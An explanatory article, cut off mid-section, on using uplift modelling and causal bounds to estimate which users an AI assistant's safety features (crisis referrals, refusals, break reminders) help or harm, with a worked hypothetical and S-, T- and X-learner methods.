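# Uplift modelling and the users whom AI safeguards harm

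## Uplift, safeguards and the people an intervention makes worse off

Uplift modelling uses statistical methods to estimate how much an intervention changes the outcome for each kind of person. The name comes from marketing. A shop that emails a discount to all its customers will reach many who would have bought anyway, and it may annoy a few into leaving. Marketers call those few "sleeping dogs", a term associated with retention campaigns that prompted some customers to cancel. In principle, the same methods suit any intervention that can be given to some people and withheld from others, including the safety features of AI assistants.

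A safeguard, a feature of an AI product meant to prevent harm, can help users on average and still harm some of them. Uplift modelling might identify them. No published study appears to have fitted an uplift model to an assistant's safeguard, so the case for trying rests on theory and on evidence from other settings.

Most of these interventions are short pieces of text. An assistant may refuse a request or refer a user in crisis to a helpline, and a filter may block part of the assistant's output. Other messages are nudges, prompts meant to change what a user does without removing any option, such as a reminder to take a break or a notice that the chatbot is not human.

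ChatGPT combines several of these. OpenAI, its developer, trains it to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources instead, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT may also suggest a pause after extended use. OpenAI introduced this reminder in August 2025, and its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) showed it as a pop-up with a button to continue. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, lets an adult user name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Human reviewers then look at the case, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message without any transcript. Schenck's *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*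 (2026) reported that Google's chatbot Gemini filters its output when it talks with children.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each opening with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The first reply contained a crisis referral in 99.7% of the conversations. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026. But the audit had no human participants, so it did not measure how referrals affect the people who read them.

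Interviews suggest that the effect of safeguards varies a good deal between users. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. Another distrusted the American crisis line 988, which had once checked her location, and said stock advice to take a walk outside could distress disabled users like her. In nineteen earlier interviews by Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), reported in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, most participants said safety messages had disrupted conversations they valued, and for some the messages felt like rejection at a bad moment. Participants also wanted better guardrails.

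Clinicians and researchers have proposed reasons for such harm. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that an abrupt refusal can repeat the experience of abandonment for someone already in distress. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues more narrowly that therapy requires clients to stay with distressing material, and that models trained to be safe and helpful interrupt this. Experts interviewed for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) expected that Trusted Contact would also suit some people better than others. One thought it could help people who already know the value of human contact in a crisis. Another doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up.

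All this is testimony and expert judgment. Saying that a safeguard harmed someone means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A user who felt worse after a referral might have felt even worse without one, and the user who was grateful might have gone to the crisis centre anyway.

### Two outcomes for every user

Statisticians have a notation for that comparison, which *Uplift Regression* (2019) traces to Neyman in 1923 and Rubin in 1974. For a user i, let Yᵢ(1) be the outcome with the safeguard and Yᵢ(0) the outcome without it. These are the user's potential outcomes. The effect of the safeguard on this user is the difference between them:

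τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Nobody can observe τᵢ. Each user either gets the safeguard or does not, and the other outcome never occurs. Averages are easier to reach. The average effect over all users, also known as the average treatment effect or ATE, is

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean. Uplift is the same mean taken only over users who share a set of recorded features x, such as age, hours of use or signs of distress in earlier conversations:

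τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE), written τ(x), is the average effect of the safeguard on users with features x. When τ(x) is below zero, those users form a harmed group, meaning that on average they do worse with the safeguard than without it.

Zhang, Li and Liu (2021), in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*, set out when data can reveal this quantity. Write T = 1 for users who got the safeguard and T = 0 for users who did not. Under three assumptions, uplift equals a difference between two averages that anyone with the data can compute:

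τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

One assumption, overlap, is that users of every kind have some chance of getting the safeguard and some chance of not getting it. A referral that follows nearly every disclosure of suicidal thoughts violates this assumption because almost no comparable users go without it. Another assumption, unconfoundedness, is that among users with the same recorded features, who gets the safeguard is unrelated to how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this, but a safeguard that switches on when a user sounds desperate meets this condition only if the recorded features capture everything about the desperation that also affects the outcome. The last assumption is that one user's safeguard does not change another user's outcome, and it matters again for safeguards that protect other people.

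Zhang and colleagues describe an uplift analysis of radiotherapy for breast cancer that divided patients into four subgroups by gene expression. Radiotherapy improved survival in two subgroups, made little difference in one and worsened survival in the other. An average over all the patients would have hidden these differences.

### A safeguard that helps on average

In a hypothetical example, developers add a safeguard to an AI assistant to protect its users. The outcome is whether a user is doing well after four weeks. One user in five is distressed at the start.

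| Users | Share of all users | Doing well without the safeguard | Doing well with it | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 20% | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| All users | 100% | 70% | 71.2% | +1.2 |

The average effect weights each group's uplift by its share of users: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 4 = +1.2. Among 10,000 users, the safeguard results in 200 fewer distressed users doing well and 320 more of the others doing well, a net gain of 120. A company that looked only at the average would correctly conclude that the safeguard works for its users as a whole, but it would miss the harm to distressed users, who started out worst off.

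The average also depends on who uses the product. With these two uplifts, it falls to zero when distressed users make up two sevenths of users, or about 29%. The same safeguard could therefore pass a test in a general-purpose assistant and fail in a companion app with more distressed users, even if its effect on each group is the same in both products.

Uplift describes groups, while the marketing vocabulary sorts individuals. When the outcome is a plain yes or no, a person's two potential outcomes allow four combinations. *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) credits the scheme to Kane and colleagues, who published it in 2014 for customers who may or may not buy. Restated for a safeguard, it looks like this:

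| | Would do well without the safeguard | Would do badly without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well with it | Sure thing: fine either way | Persuadable: the safeguard helps |
| Would do badly with it | Sleeping dog: the safeguard harms | Lost cause: the safeguard makes no difference |

The labels are blunt, and "lost cause" is an ugly name for someone whom one particular message fails to help. A different kind of support might still work for that person.

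A sleeping dog in this table is a harmed individual, someone who would have done well without the safeguard and does badly with it. The guide *Types of customers* notes that a customer's type is always hidden, since a firm cannot both contact and not contact the same person. An observation can narrow the type to two possibilities. A user who got the safeguard and is doing badly is either a sleeping dog or a lost cause, and one who went without it and is doing well is either a sleeping dog or a sure thing. So an experiment can detect a harmed group, though that group may well contain individuals who gain.

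Marketers and safety teams also focus on different cells of the table. *Types of customers* treats persuadables as the only worthwhile target, because messages to anyone else waste part of the budget. An extra line of text in a chatbot's reply costs almost nothing, so safety teams have little reason to exclude the sure things and lost causes. Their main reason to leave anyone out is that the safeguard would make the sleeping dogs worse off.

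### Being at risk and being helped

Companies put much of their effort into detecting which users are at risk, and the crisis safeguards described above switch on when a system detects that risk. Finding the users whom a safeguard helps is a different task. In the notation above, risk depends on the expected outcome without the safeguard, E[Y(0) | X], whereas benefit depends on the expected difference the safeguard makes, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) presents risk and benefit as rival bases for deciding who should receive an intervention.

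In the invented example, the two rules lead to opposite choices. Without the safeguard, 70% of distressed users do badly, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, giving the safeguard only to distressed users, the high-risk group, would leave 200 fewer people doing well, while giving it only to everyone else would leave 320 more doing well. A perfect detector of distress would not change these figures, but would only deliver the safeguard more reliably to the people it harms.

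Outside AI, targeting people by risk and targeting them by expected benefit have favoured different people in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment that sent text and email reminders to community college students in New York who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. The researchers then compared ways of choosing whom to remind if a college could reach only some students. Choosing those least likely to file, who seem to need the reminder most, did very poorly. The best plan put students with a middling chance of filing first, and by reaching half of all students it achieved about three quarters of the gain from reminding everyone. The experiment is evidence that risk can be a poor guide to benefit, but not that nudges harm people,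 since the researchers found no sign that reminders put any students off filing.

Risk is sometimes a better guide to who will benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) analysed five randomised trials, on subjects ranging from grants for poor families in India to acupuncture for headaches. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, though benefits varied widely among people at the same level of risk. Targeting by estimated benefit did clearly better than targeting by risk when the researchers gave their model part of the outcome in advance, which no real programme could do. With the features that most of the trials had recorded, the estimates were too inaccurate to deliver that gain. A company with richer records might do better, but it would have to demonstrate that.

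The people at highest risk may not be the ones who benefit most from crisis referrals. Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. But in their audit, chatbots kept up referrals through an average of 1.26 more refusals when the scripted user expressed an intention to die than when the user only wished to be dead. This may be the right response to greater danger, but the researchers write that no one has tested which kind of reply best supports a person who has turned down a referral.

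The principle that the worst off deserve priority supports targeting a safeguard at high-risk users only if the safeguard helps them. If the uplift in that group is negative, extra concern for its members strengthens the case against the safeguard. A company can still use risk predictions to choose which groups to examine separately in a trial.

### Protecting users and protecting other people

The safeguard discussed so far protects the person using the assistant, but some safeguards protect other people. A refusal to explain how to make a poison or write a convincing fraud letter is meant to protect possible victims, and most of the people who run into it may be students, novelists or curious people. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said that safeguards had to be built in, but that most people using a model are not trying to trick it and are "trying to get help."

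Uplift on a user's own outcome cannot measure the benefit of a refusal meant to protect other people, because the calculation assumes that what happens to one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. The potential victim of a poisoning is usually not even a user in the data. If the table in the invented example described a refusal of this sort, the ten-point loss among distressed users would still be a real harm, but it would not by itself show that the refusal was wrong, because the refusal might prevent greater harm to others. A company would have to estimate the prevented harm separately, and a four-week trial of ordinary size is unlikely to measure it when the events are rare and severe.

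Negative uplift counts much more directly against a safeguard meant to protect its user than against one meant to protect other people. If the safeguard is for the user, the company has grounds to change it for the harmed group or withhold it from them. If a refusal protects other people, exempting the harmed group could allow the harm it was meant to prevent. The more promising use of uplift in that case is to compare two wordings of the refusal that reveal equally little, and keep the one that harms distressed users less.

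Some features affect both the user and other people. Trusted Contact exists to protect the user, but it also sends a worrying message to a friend or parent, whose wellbeing a study of users would not record.

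## How many users are harmed: what an experiment can and cannot reveal

In the invented example, the safeguard lowers the share of distressed users who do well from 30% to 20%. A large enough trial would establish that drop, but not how many people the safeguard had harmed. Among 2,000 distressed users, the drop could come from 200 people who would have done well without the safeguard but do badly with it. The trial results would be the same if there were 600 such people and another 400 who do well only because of the safeguard.

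The share of all users who are harmed individuals is the fraction negatively affected, or FNA. With 1 standing for doing well and 0 for doing badly, it is

FNA = P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0)

Some statisticians prefer the name "treatment harm rate", which refers to the same quantity, as *Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (2026) points out.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, illustrates the difficulty using an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. Half the users click when they see version A, and half click when they see version B, so the average effect of switching to B is zero. The switch could affect nobody, or it could turn every clicker into a non-clicker and vice versa, helping half the users and harming the other half. Anything in between is also possible. If each user's two outcomes were like separate tosses of a fair coin, the switch would harm a quarter of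 them.

Recruiting more users does not help. A trial yields two rates, one for each arm, and a bigger trial pins them down more precisely. The FNA depends on how the two outcomes pair up within the same person, and no participant supplies both. (Randomising one user many times, as a company could do with break reminders, gets round part of this but brings problems of its own.)

### The range that the data allow

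m₀(x) is the share of users with features x who do well without the safeguard, and m₁(x) is the share who do well with it. Kallus proves that a trial determines the fraction negatively affected (FNA) only if, for almost every kind of user, at least one of these rates is exactly 0 or 1. If all users of some kind do well without the safeguard, then everyone who does badly with it was harmed, and researchers can count them. If all of them do badly without it, it cannot harm any of them. For an outcome such as a person's wellbeing after four weeks, the rates are not exactly 0 or 1, so a trial cannot determine the FNA.

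Data can still limit the possibilities. Take users with the same features x, and let h(x) be the share of them who are sleeping dogs, or harmed individuals. Everyone in that share does well without the safeguard, so h(x) cannot exceed m₀(x). Everyone in it also does badly with the safeguard, so h(x) cannot exceed 1 − m₁(x). For the lower limit, note that uplift equals the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. If uplift is −10 points, there must be at least ten sleeping dogs per hundred users, and more if there are any persuadables to make up for. Averaging these limits over all kinds of users gives

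lowest possible FNA = E[max{m₀(X) − m₁(X), 0}]

highest possible FNA = E[min{m₀(X), 1 − m₁(X)}]

The limits within each kind of user are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, an old result in probability. Kallus shows that the averaged bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data. No analysis of the same data can therefore narrow the range without further assumptions.

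In the invented example, 70% of users do well without the safeguard and 71.2% with it. An analyst who knows nothing else about the users can say only that the share harmed is between 0 and 28.8%, where the upper limit is the share who do badly with the safeguard. If the analyst can also tell which users are distressed, the range narrows to between 2% and 18.8%. The table shows the two extremes for 10,000 users.

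| | Distressed, fewest harmed | Distressed, most harmed | Everyone else, fewest harmed | Everyone else, most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping dogs (harmed) | 200 | 600 | 0 | 1,280 |
| Persuadables (helped) | 0 | 400 | 320 | 1,600 |
| Sure things | 400 | 0 | 6,400 | 5,120 |
| Lost causes | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,280 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns users who are not distressed, the group that gains on average. In Kallus's proof, the width of the range is the average, over all users, of the smallest of m₀(x), 1 − m₀(x), m₁(x) and 1 − m₁(x). That average is 20 points for distressed users and 16 for the others, but the others are four times as numerous, so they contribute more to the total width. The range closes only as outcomes become predictable, so a feature that predicts how users will fare can lower the upper bound even if it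 has nothing to do with how the safeguard works.

The lower bound is the average size of the negative uplifts, with positive uplifts counted as zero, so it rises above zero only if the analyst finds a harmed group. In the example, the 2% comes entirely from the distressed users. A company that never recorded distress would have a lower bound of zero and no proof that the safeguard had harmed anyone. The bound also doesn't identify which individuals within the group were harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the people whose uplift is zero or negative and describing how they differ from the rest.

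### What real trials have yielded

Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment with unemployed people in France, who received either standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms. The outcome was whether they found a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so an official might reasonably have made the switch, particularly if it saved money. Without using the job seekers' features, Kallus could not rule out that the switch would harm nobody. With the features recorded before the experiment, the lower bound was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work with a private counsellor would therefore have remained unemployed with a public one. The same held for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The features did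 not predict especially well who would find work, which is mildly encouraging for companies with much richer records.

The calculation requires estimates of m₀(x) and m₁(x), usually from a machine-learning model, and errors in the model can lead a safety team to overestimate how many users its product harms. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, simulated trials of 500 people in which the treatment harmed only 0.1% of them. When they put the predictions of one common method, nearest neighbours, directly into the formulas, the estimated range for the harm rate ran on average from 2.5% to 11.7%. The range missed the true figure in all 1,000 simulated trials.

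Liang and Wu's remedy is to use the model only to sort people into groups. The model estimates each person's chances of doing well and of doing badly, both with the treatment and without it. The highest of these four chances determines which of four groups the person goes into. The researchers then count the actual outcomes in each arm of each group, among people the model was not trained on, and apply the simple bounds. They prove that four groups are enough to reach the sharp bounds if the sorting is right. If it is wrong, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid in large samples, because they depend only on the random assignment. In the same simulations, the average range became 0.1% to 15.2%. The range contained the true value about three quarters of the time and otherwise missed by very little.

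They also reanalysed ACTG 175, a 1990s trial of HIV drugs, comparing a two-drug combination with one of the drugs alone. The outcome was whether a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had risen after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the share of patients who improved by 11.9 percentage points. Without patient features, the share harmed could have been anything from 0 to 43.6%. With them, one version of the method narrowed this to between 0.4% and 31.8%, but the lower end fell back to zero once the researchers allowed for sampling error. So even a successful trial with good medical records could not show whether the combination harms almost no one or nearly a third of patients. A trial of a chatbot safeguard would probably leave a similarly wide range, since a person's mood a month later is not much easier to predict than a cell count.

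*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) extends this kind of protection to outcomes with more than two values, such as a wellbeing questionnaire score. In a randomised experiment, its confidence bounds remain valid in large samples no matter how inaccurate the prediction model is. Analysts can also try several models and sets of features and keep the tightest bound, provided they correct for having searched.

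Analysts can get a single number instead of a range by adding an assumption. A common one is that, among users with the same recorded features, the outcome with the safeguard is statistically independent of the outcome without it. In the invented example, this puts the share harmed at 15.0%. A weaker assumption is that people who would do well without the safeguard are also more likely than similar users to do well with it, which makes 15.0% the upper bound. This is plausible when some users have more friends or better health than the records show, since both help with or without a safeguard. It could fail for a crisis referral that helps isolated users but offends those who already have a therapist. Liang and Wu avoid such assumptions because no trial can test them.

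### Harm under the best available policy

Judged by uplift, the best policy gives the safeguard only to groups that gain from it. In the invented example, that is everyone except the distressed users. This policy may still harm individuals. Up to 1,280 of the 8,000 users who get the safeguard might do badly with it when they would have done well without it, and up to 400 distressed users might go without a safeguard that would have helped them.

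Kallus counts both kinds of mistake together and finds that, for the best policy by uplift, the lower bound is always zero, so a trial can never prove that this policy gives anyone the wrong option. The upper bound is nearly always above zero, and here it is 16.8% of users. The policy acts on group averages, and a group that gains on average can contain people who lose. Better features would allow finer groups, but some groups would still mix people who gain with people who lose until the features predicted outcomes perfectly.

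A developer who cannot identify the harmed users might still learn how the harm happens. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives bounds that divide the FNA between a treatment's direct effect and its effect through an intermediate step. A cancer drug, for instance, can shrink a tumour but also cause severe side effects. A crisis referral might help by prompting a phone call and harm by making the user feel rejected, in which case rewording it could be more useful than withholding it.

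### Whether hidden harm should change the decision

Suppose a developer knows that the safeguard raises the share of other users who do well from 80% to 84%, and that it may harm up to 16% of them. Statisticians disagree about whether this possible harm should influence the decision to use the safeguard. They have argued mostly about drugs, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that decisions should depend on a person's own response to a treatment rather than on the uplift among similar people. A drug with no average effect, like the change in Kallus's A/B test, might do nothing to anyone, or it might save some patients and kill as many others. A patient has good reason to care which. Mueller and Pearl propose combining trial data with records of how people fared when they chose for themselves. This can narrow the range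 for the share harmed, and sometimes identify the exact share.

Suppose that the safeguard in the invented example began as an optional setting. Half of the distressed users switched it on, and 40% of those did well. The other half left it off, and 60% of those did well. Users who switched it on and did well thus made up 20% of all distressed users. But the trial showed that only 20% of distressed users do well when everyone gets the safeguard, so everyone who left it off would do badly with it. By the same reasoning, everyone who switched it on would do badly without it. The safeguard therefore harms 30% of distressed users, the top of the earlier range, and helps 20%. These figures are extreme, and ordinary records would usually narrow the range without reducing it to a single figure. The argument also assumes that the records and the trial cover the same kind of people, and that the safeguard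 works the same way whether a user chooses it or a company assigns it.

Dawid and Senn replied in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), calling the approach "dangerously misguided". They defend the traditional rule of estimating how people like the patient fare under each option and picking the better one. In one example they discuss, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. Mueller and Pearl's method implies that the drug helps 49% of men and harms 21%. Dawid and Senn argue that this split gives a man no reason to refuse the drug, since taking it raises his chance of recovery from 21% to 49%. In the invented example, their rule selects the best policy by uplift, regardless of the number of sleeping dogs.

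Sarvet and Stensrud argue in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine – an alternative perspective"* (2024) that Mueller and Pearl compared the methods unfairly, because they let only their own method use the records of people's choices. In the optional-setting example, a user's choice is another feature. Uplift is +40 points among distressed users who would switch the safeguard on and −60 among those who would leave it off. Given this feature, Dawid and Senn's rule would offer the safeguard to the first group and withhold it from the second. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful when both use the same information.

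Their result suggests an easy way to improve trials of assistants. Before randomly assigning users, a company could ask them whether they would want the safeguard, and then estimate uplift separately for each answer. It should not assume that users always choose well, because some people who decline a crisis referral may be among those who would gain most from it. The separate estimates would show this too.

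### Counting harm as worse than a failure to help

People who agree that harm exists can still disagree about how much weight to give it. Many doctors hold that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. Mueller and Pearl include this harm aversion in their rule as a number, λ. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) presents the rule as justifying treatment when the average effect is at least λ times the probability of harm. When λ is zero, only the average effect matters, so *Quantifying Harm* (2022) interprets the proposal as a generalisation of the rule that Dawid and Senn defend.

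Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, work out what to do when nobody knows the probability of harm. They assign a gain u_g to treating a person whom the treatment helps and a loss u_l to treating a person whom it harms. If treatment itself costs nothing, the ideal rule is to treat people with features x when

τ(x) ≥ (u_l / u_g − 1) × h(x)

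The ratio u_l / u_g is how many times worse it is to harm someone than to miss a chance to help someone, and λ is this ratio minus one. When the ratio is 1, the term with h(x) disappears and the decision depends only on uplift. Otherwise it also depends on h(x), which the trial can only bound, so Ben-Michael and colleagues look for rules that limit the damage in the worst case. One version limits how much worse a policy could be than treating nobody. Another limits regret, the shortfall from what someone who knew h(x) would have achieved.

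Applied to the invented example, the rules give these answers:

| Rule | Distressed users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift alone | Withhold | Give |
| Never risk doing worse than no safeguard | Withhold | Give if harm counts at most 1.25 times as much |
| Smallest possible regret | Withhold | Give if harm counts at most 1.5 times as much |

The figure of 1.25 comes from the worst case in the earlier table, where the safeguard harms 16% of the other users and helps 20% (20 / 16 = 1.25). The regret rule is more lenient because it also includes what the company would lose by withholding a safeguard that turned out to harm nobody. If the company had to choose one setting for all users, the worst case would be 18.8% harmed and 20% helped, so the cautious limit would drop to about 1.06 and almost any extra weight on harm would block the safeguard.

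Every rule in the table withholds the safeguard from distressed users, so a company that finds a harmed group can act without taking sides in the dispute, which is about users who gain on average.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested their approach on records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had a diagnostic catheter threaded into the artery that leads to the lungs. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they estimated that the catheter raised deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average, though some groups seemed to benefit. As they gave more weight to harm, their rules recommended the catheter for fewer patients. Giving it to nearly everyone might harm up to 30% of patients, while giving it to almost nobody might deny a benefit to up to 25%. Doctors did not assign the catheter at random, so the estimates depend on the records capturing every important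 difference between patients.

Sarvet and Stensrud state in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will in general let more people die than one that follows average effects. In the invented example, a developer who counted harm twice as heavily would withhold the safeguard from everyone else under both cautious rules. Per 10,000 users, 320 fewer people would be doing well, and the developer would have protected an unknown number of others, possibly none.

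Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that weighting harms more heavily than benefits can lead to a paradox. A player must choose between two guns, one that kills with probability one in six and one that kills with probability one in seven. If the first gun is the default and lives saved by switching count half as much as lives lost by switching, the calculation favours the deadlier gun. They conclude that anyone who wants such weights should assign each person a probability of doing well under each option, rather than treat each person's two outcomes as fixed. This suits users of an assistant, whose state after four weeks may depend on a lost job or a new friend as well as on the safeguard. For some of them, the safeguard may only change the odds of doing well, so there may be no fact about whether they are sleeping dogs.

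Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend unequal weights with the same numbers in a different setting. A judge can release a defendant before trial or demand cash bail. 83% of released defendants avoid a new arrest, compared with 86% of those given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents an arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who hesitates to impose bail on these figures does not seem irrational, because the harm would come from the state's coercion. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that they are defined over both potential outcomes, not just the one that occurs. They reject Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, showing that it is ambiguous and, under mild conditions, removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve.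 The proof shows that unequal weights are coherent, but it is still a moral judgment whether a safeguard is more like bail or a revolver.

A company can also be misled when it tests a series of versions of a safeguard, each against the last. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct three imaginary options for tuberculosis patients: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that adopted each new option because it helped at least as many people as it harmed would end up with one that is worse, by the same standard, than no treatment. This cannot happen when outcomes are yes or no and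 harm and help count equally, because the share helped minus the share harmed then equals the average effect. It could happen if a company tested a succession of reworded referrals and measured outcomes on a five-point wellbeing scale.

Critics also object that this notion of harm treats withholding as the default. That may be natural for a drug that a patient has not yet taken, but when every user of an assistant already has a safeguard, the default could equally be to keep it, and the people harmed by a change would then be those who needed it. In the invented example, removing the safeguard from distressed users would help between 10% and 30% of them and harm between 0 and 20%. Suppose a developer counts harm twice as heavily as benefit and refuses to risk doing worse than the current product. It would keep the safeguard, because in the worst case removal helps 30% and harms 20%, and twice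 20% exceeds 30%. If the same developer had started without the safeguard, it would never have given it to these users. A decision based on uplift is the same from either starting point. That is a good reason to use uplift for the decision and to treat the bounds on individual harm as a sign that the developer should look for better features.

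## Estimating effects for each kind of user: the S-, T- and X-learners

With a single yes-or-no feature such as distress, an analyst can estimate uplift by counting how many users do well in each arm and subtracting. But a real assistant may record hundreds of features, many of them numbers on a scale, so almost no two users match on all of them. Analysts therefore use models that predict outcomes from features. A meta-learner is a method for converting these predictions into estimates of uplift, and it works with any kind of prediction model, from linear regression to neural networks. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, named two older methods the S-learner and the T-learner and introduced a third, the X-learner.

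The recipes differ most when one arm of the experiment is small. Suppose that the developers in the invented example give the safeguard to a random 95% of 10,000 users and hold out the other 5%, because they do not want to withhold something they believe in from more people than necessary. If the results match the true rates exactly, they look like this:

| | With the safeguard | Doing well | Held out | Doing well |
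|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 1,900 | 380 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 7,600 | 6,384 (84%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All users | 9,500 | 6,764 (71.2%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The true uplift is −10 points for distressed users and +4 for everyone else, as before.

### The S-learner: one model for all users

The S stands for "single". The analyst fits one model, m̂(x, t), to all 10,000 users, with the safeguard (t = 1 or t = 0) as one more input alongside the features. The hat marks an estimate. The model then predicts each user's outcome twice, once with the safeguard switched on and once with it off:

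τ̂(x) = m̂(x, 1) − m̂(x, 0)

However, most prediction methods drop or reduce the influence of inputs that add little accuracy, which is called regularisation and stops a model from fitting noise. A decision tree, for example, repeatedly splits users into two groups with different outcomes. Splitting on distress removes 31% of the variation in outcomes. Splitting on the safeguard instead would remove about 0.003%, because the gains and losses nearly cancel in the average. Even after the tree separates the distressed users, splitting them by safeguard removes only another 0.05%.

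If the analyst sets the tree to skip any split worth less than 1%, it stops after splitting on distress. It then predicts that 20.5% of distressed users and 83.8% of everyone else will do well, with or without the safeguard. The estimated uplift is zero for both groups, so the analysis reports no harmed group. Holding out half of the users would not change this, since the split on the safeguard among distressed users would still be worth only about 0.2%. A plain linear regression fails in another way, by assigning everybody the average uplift of +1.2 points unless the analyst adds a term that lets the safeguard's effect vary with distress.

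Künzel and colleagues found this kind of shrinkage in data from a trial in Miami, where canvassers held ten-minute conversations at people's doors to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The trial showed a clear average effect among 501 participants. The S-learner's average estimate was much lower, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. Its trees split mostly on participants' earlier attitudes, which predicted the outcome better than the conversation did. The X-learner's estimates from the same data gave strong evidence that only some participants had become more tolerant.

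Shrinkage helps when an intervention has no effect on most people. In the simulations in Okasa's *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022), the S-learner's estimates varied least from sample to sample at every sample size, and its overall error was competitive in the smaller samples but not in the larger ones. The drawback for a safety team is that shrinking the method's estimates towards zero also biases it towards reporting no harm.

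### The T-learner: one model for each arm

The T-learner ("two") avoids this by fitting separate models to users with the safeguard and users without it. Its estimate is the difference between their predictions:

τ̂(x) = m̂₁(x) − m̂₀(x)

The safeguard can no longer drop out, but the second model has only 500 users to learn from. Suppose the analyst, again to avoid fitting noise, forbids both models to form any group of fewer than 150 users. The model for the safeguard arm has 1,900 distressed users and separates them easily. The control model has only 100, so it cannot separate them and predicts 70% for everyone. The estimates become

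distressed users: 20% − 70% = −50 points

everyone else: 84% − 70% = +14 points

These estimates are far from −10 and +4, but their average weighted by group size is still +1.2 points, so an analyst who checked the model against the trial's overall result would notice nothing wrong.

Both signs are right here only by luck. If the safeguard had helped distressed users, raising the share who do well from 30% to 40%, the same method would have estimated 40% − 70% = −30 points and wrongly reported that it harmed them. With a control model this coarse, the method counts differences in baseline risk as uplift, so any group that tends to do badly can look harmed and any group that tends to do well can look helped.

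Loosening the rule causes the opposite problem. If the models are allowed to form groups with only ten held-out distressed users, the estimate changes by 20 or 30 points when two or three of them do better or worse by chance. A group with a true uplift of −10 would appear to gain about one time in four. *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* (Salditt, Eckes and Nestler, 2023) describes how, when the arms are very unequal in size, reducing one of these errors in the T-learner increases the other.

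More fundamentally, the T-learner fits each of its models to predict outcomes, not the difference between them. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017), in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, noted that this matters most when data are scarce or when the uplift is much weaker than other influences on the outcome, as they said it usually is in practice. The T-learner does best when both arms are large and outcomes follow quite different patterns in each.

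### The X-learner: filling in the missing outcome

The X-learner begins with the same two models. It then uses each one to fill in the outcome that users in the other arm never had. For a user with the safeguard, the imputed effect is the actual outcome minus the control model's prediction. For a held-out user, it is the prediction for the safeguard arm minus the actual outcome:

Dᵢ = Yᵢ − m̂₀(Xᵢ) for users with the safeguard

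Dᵢ = m̂₁(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ for held-out users

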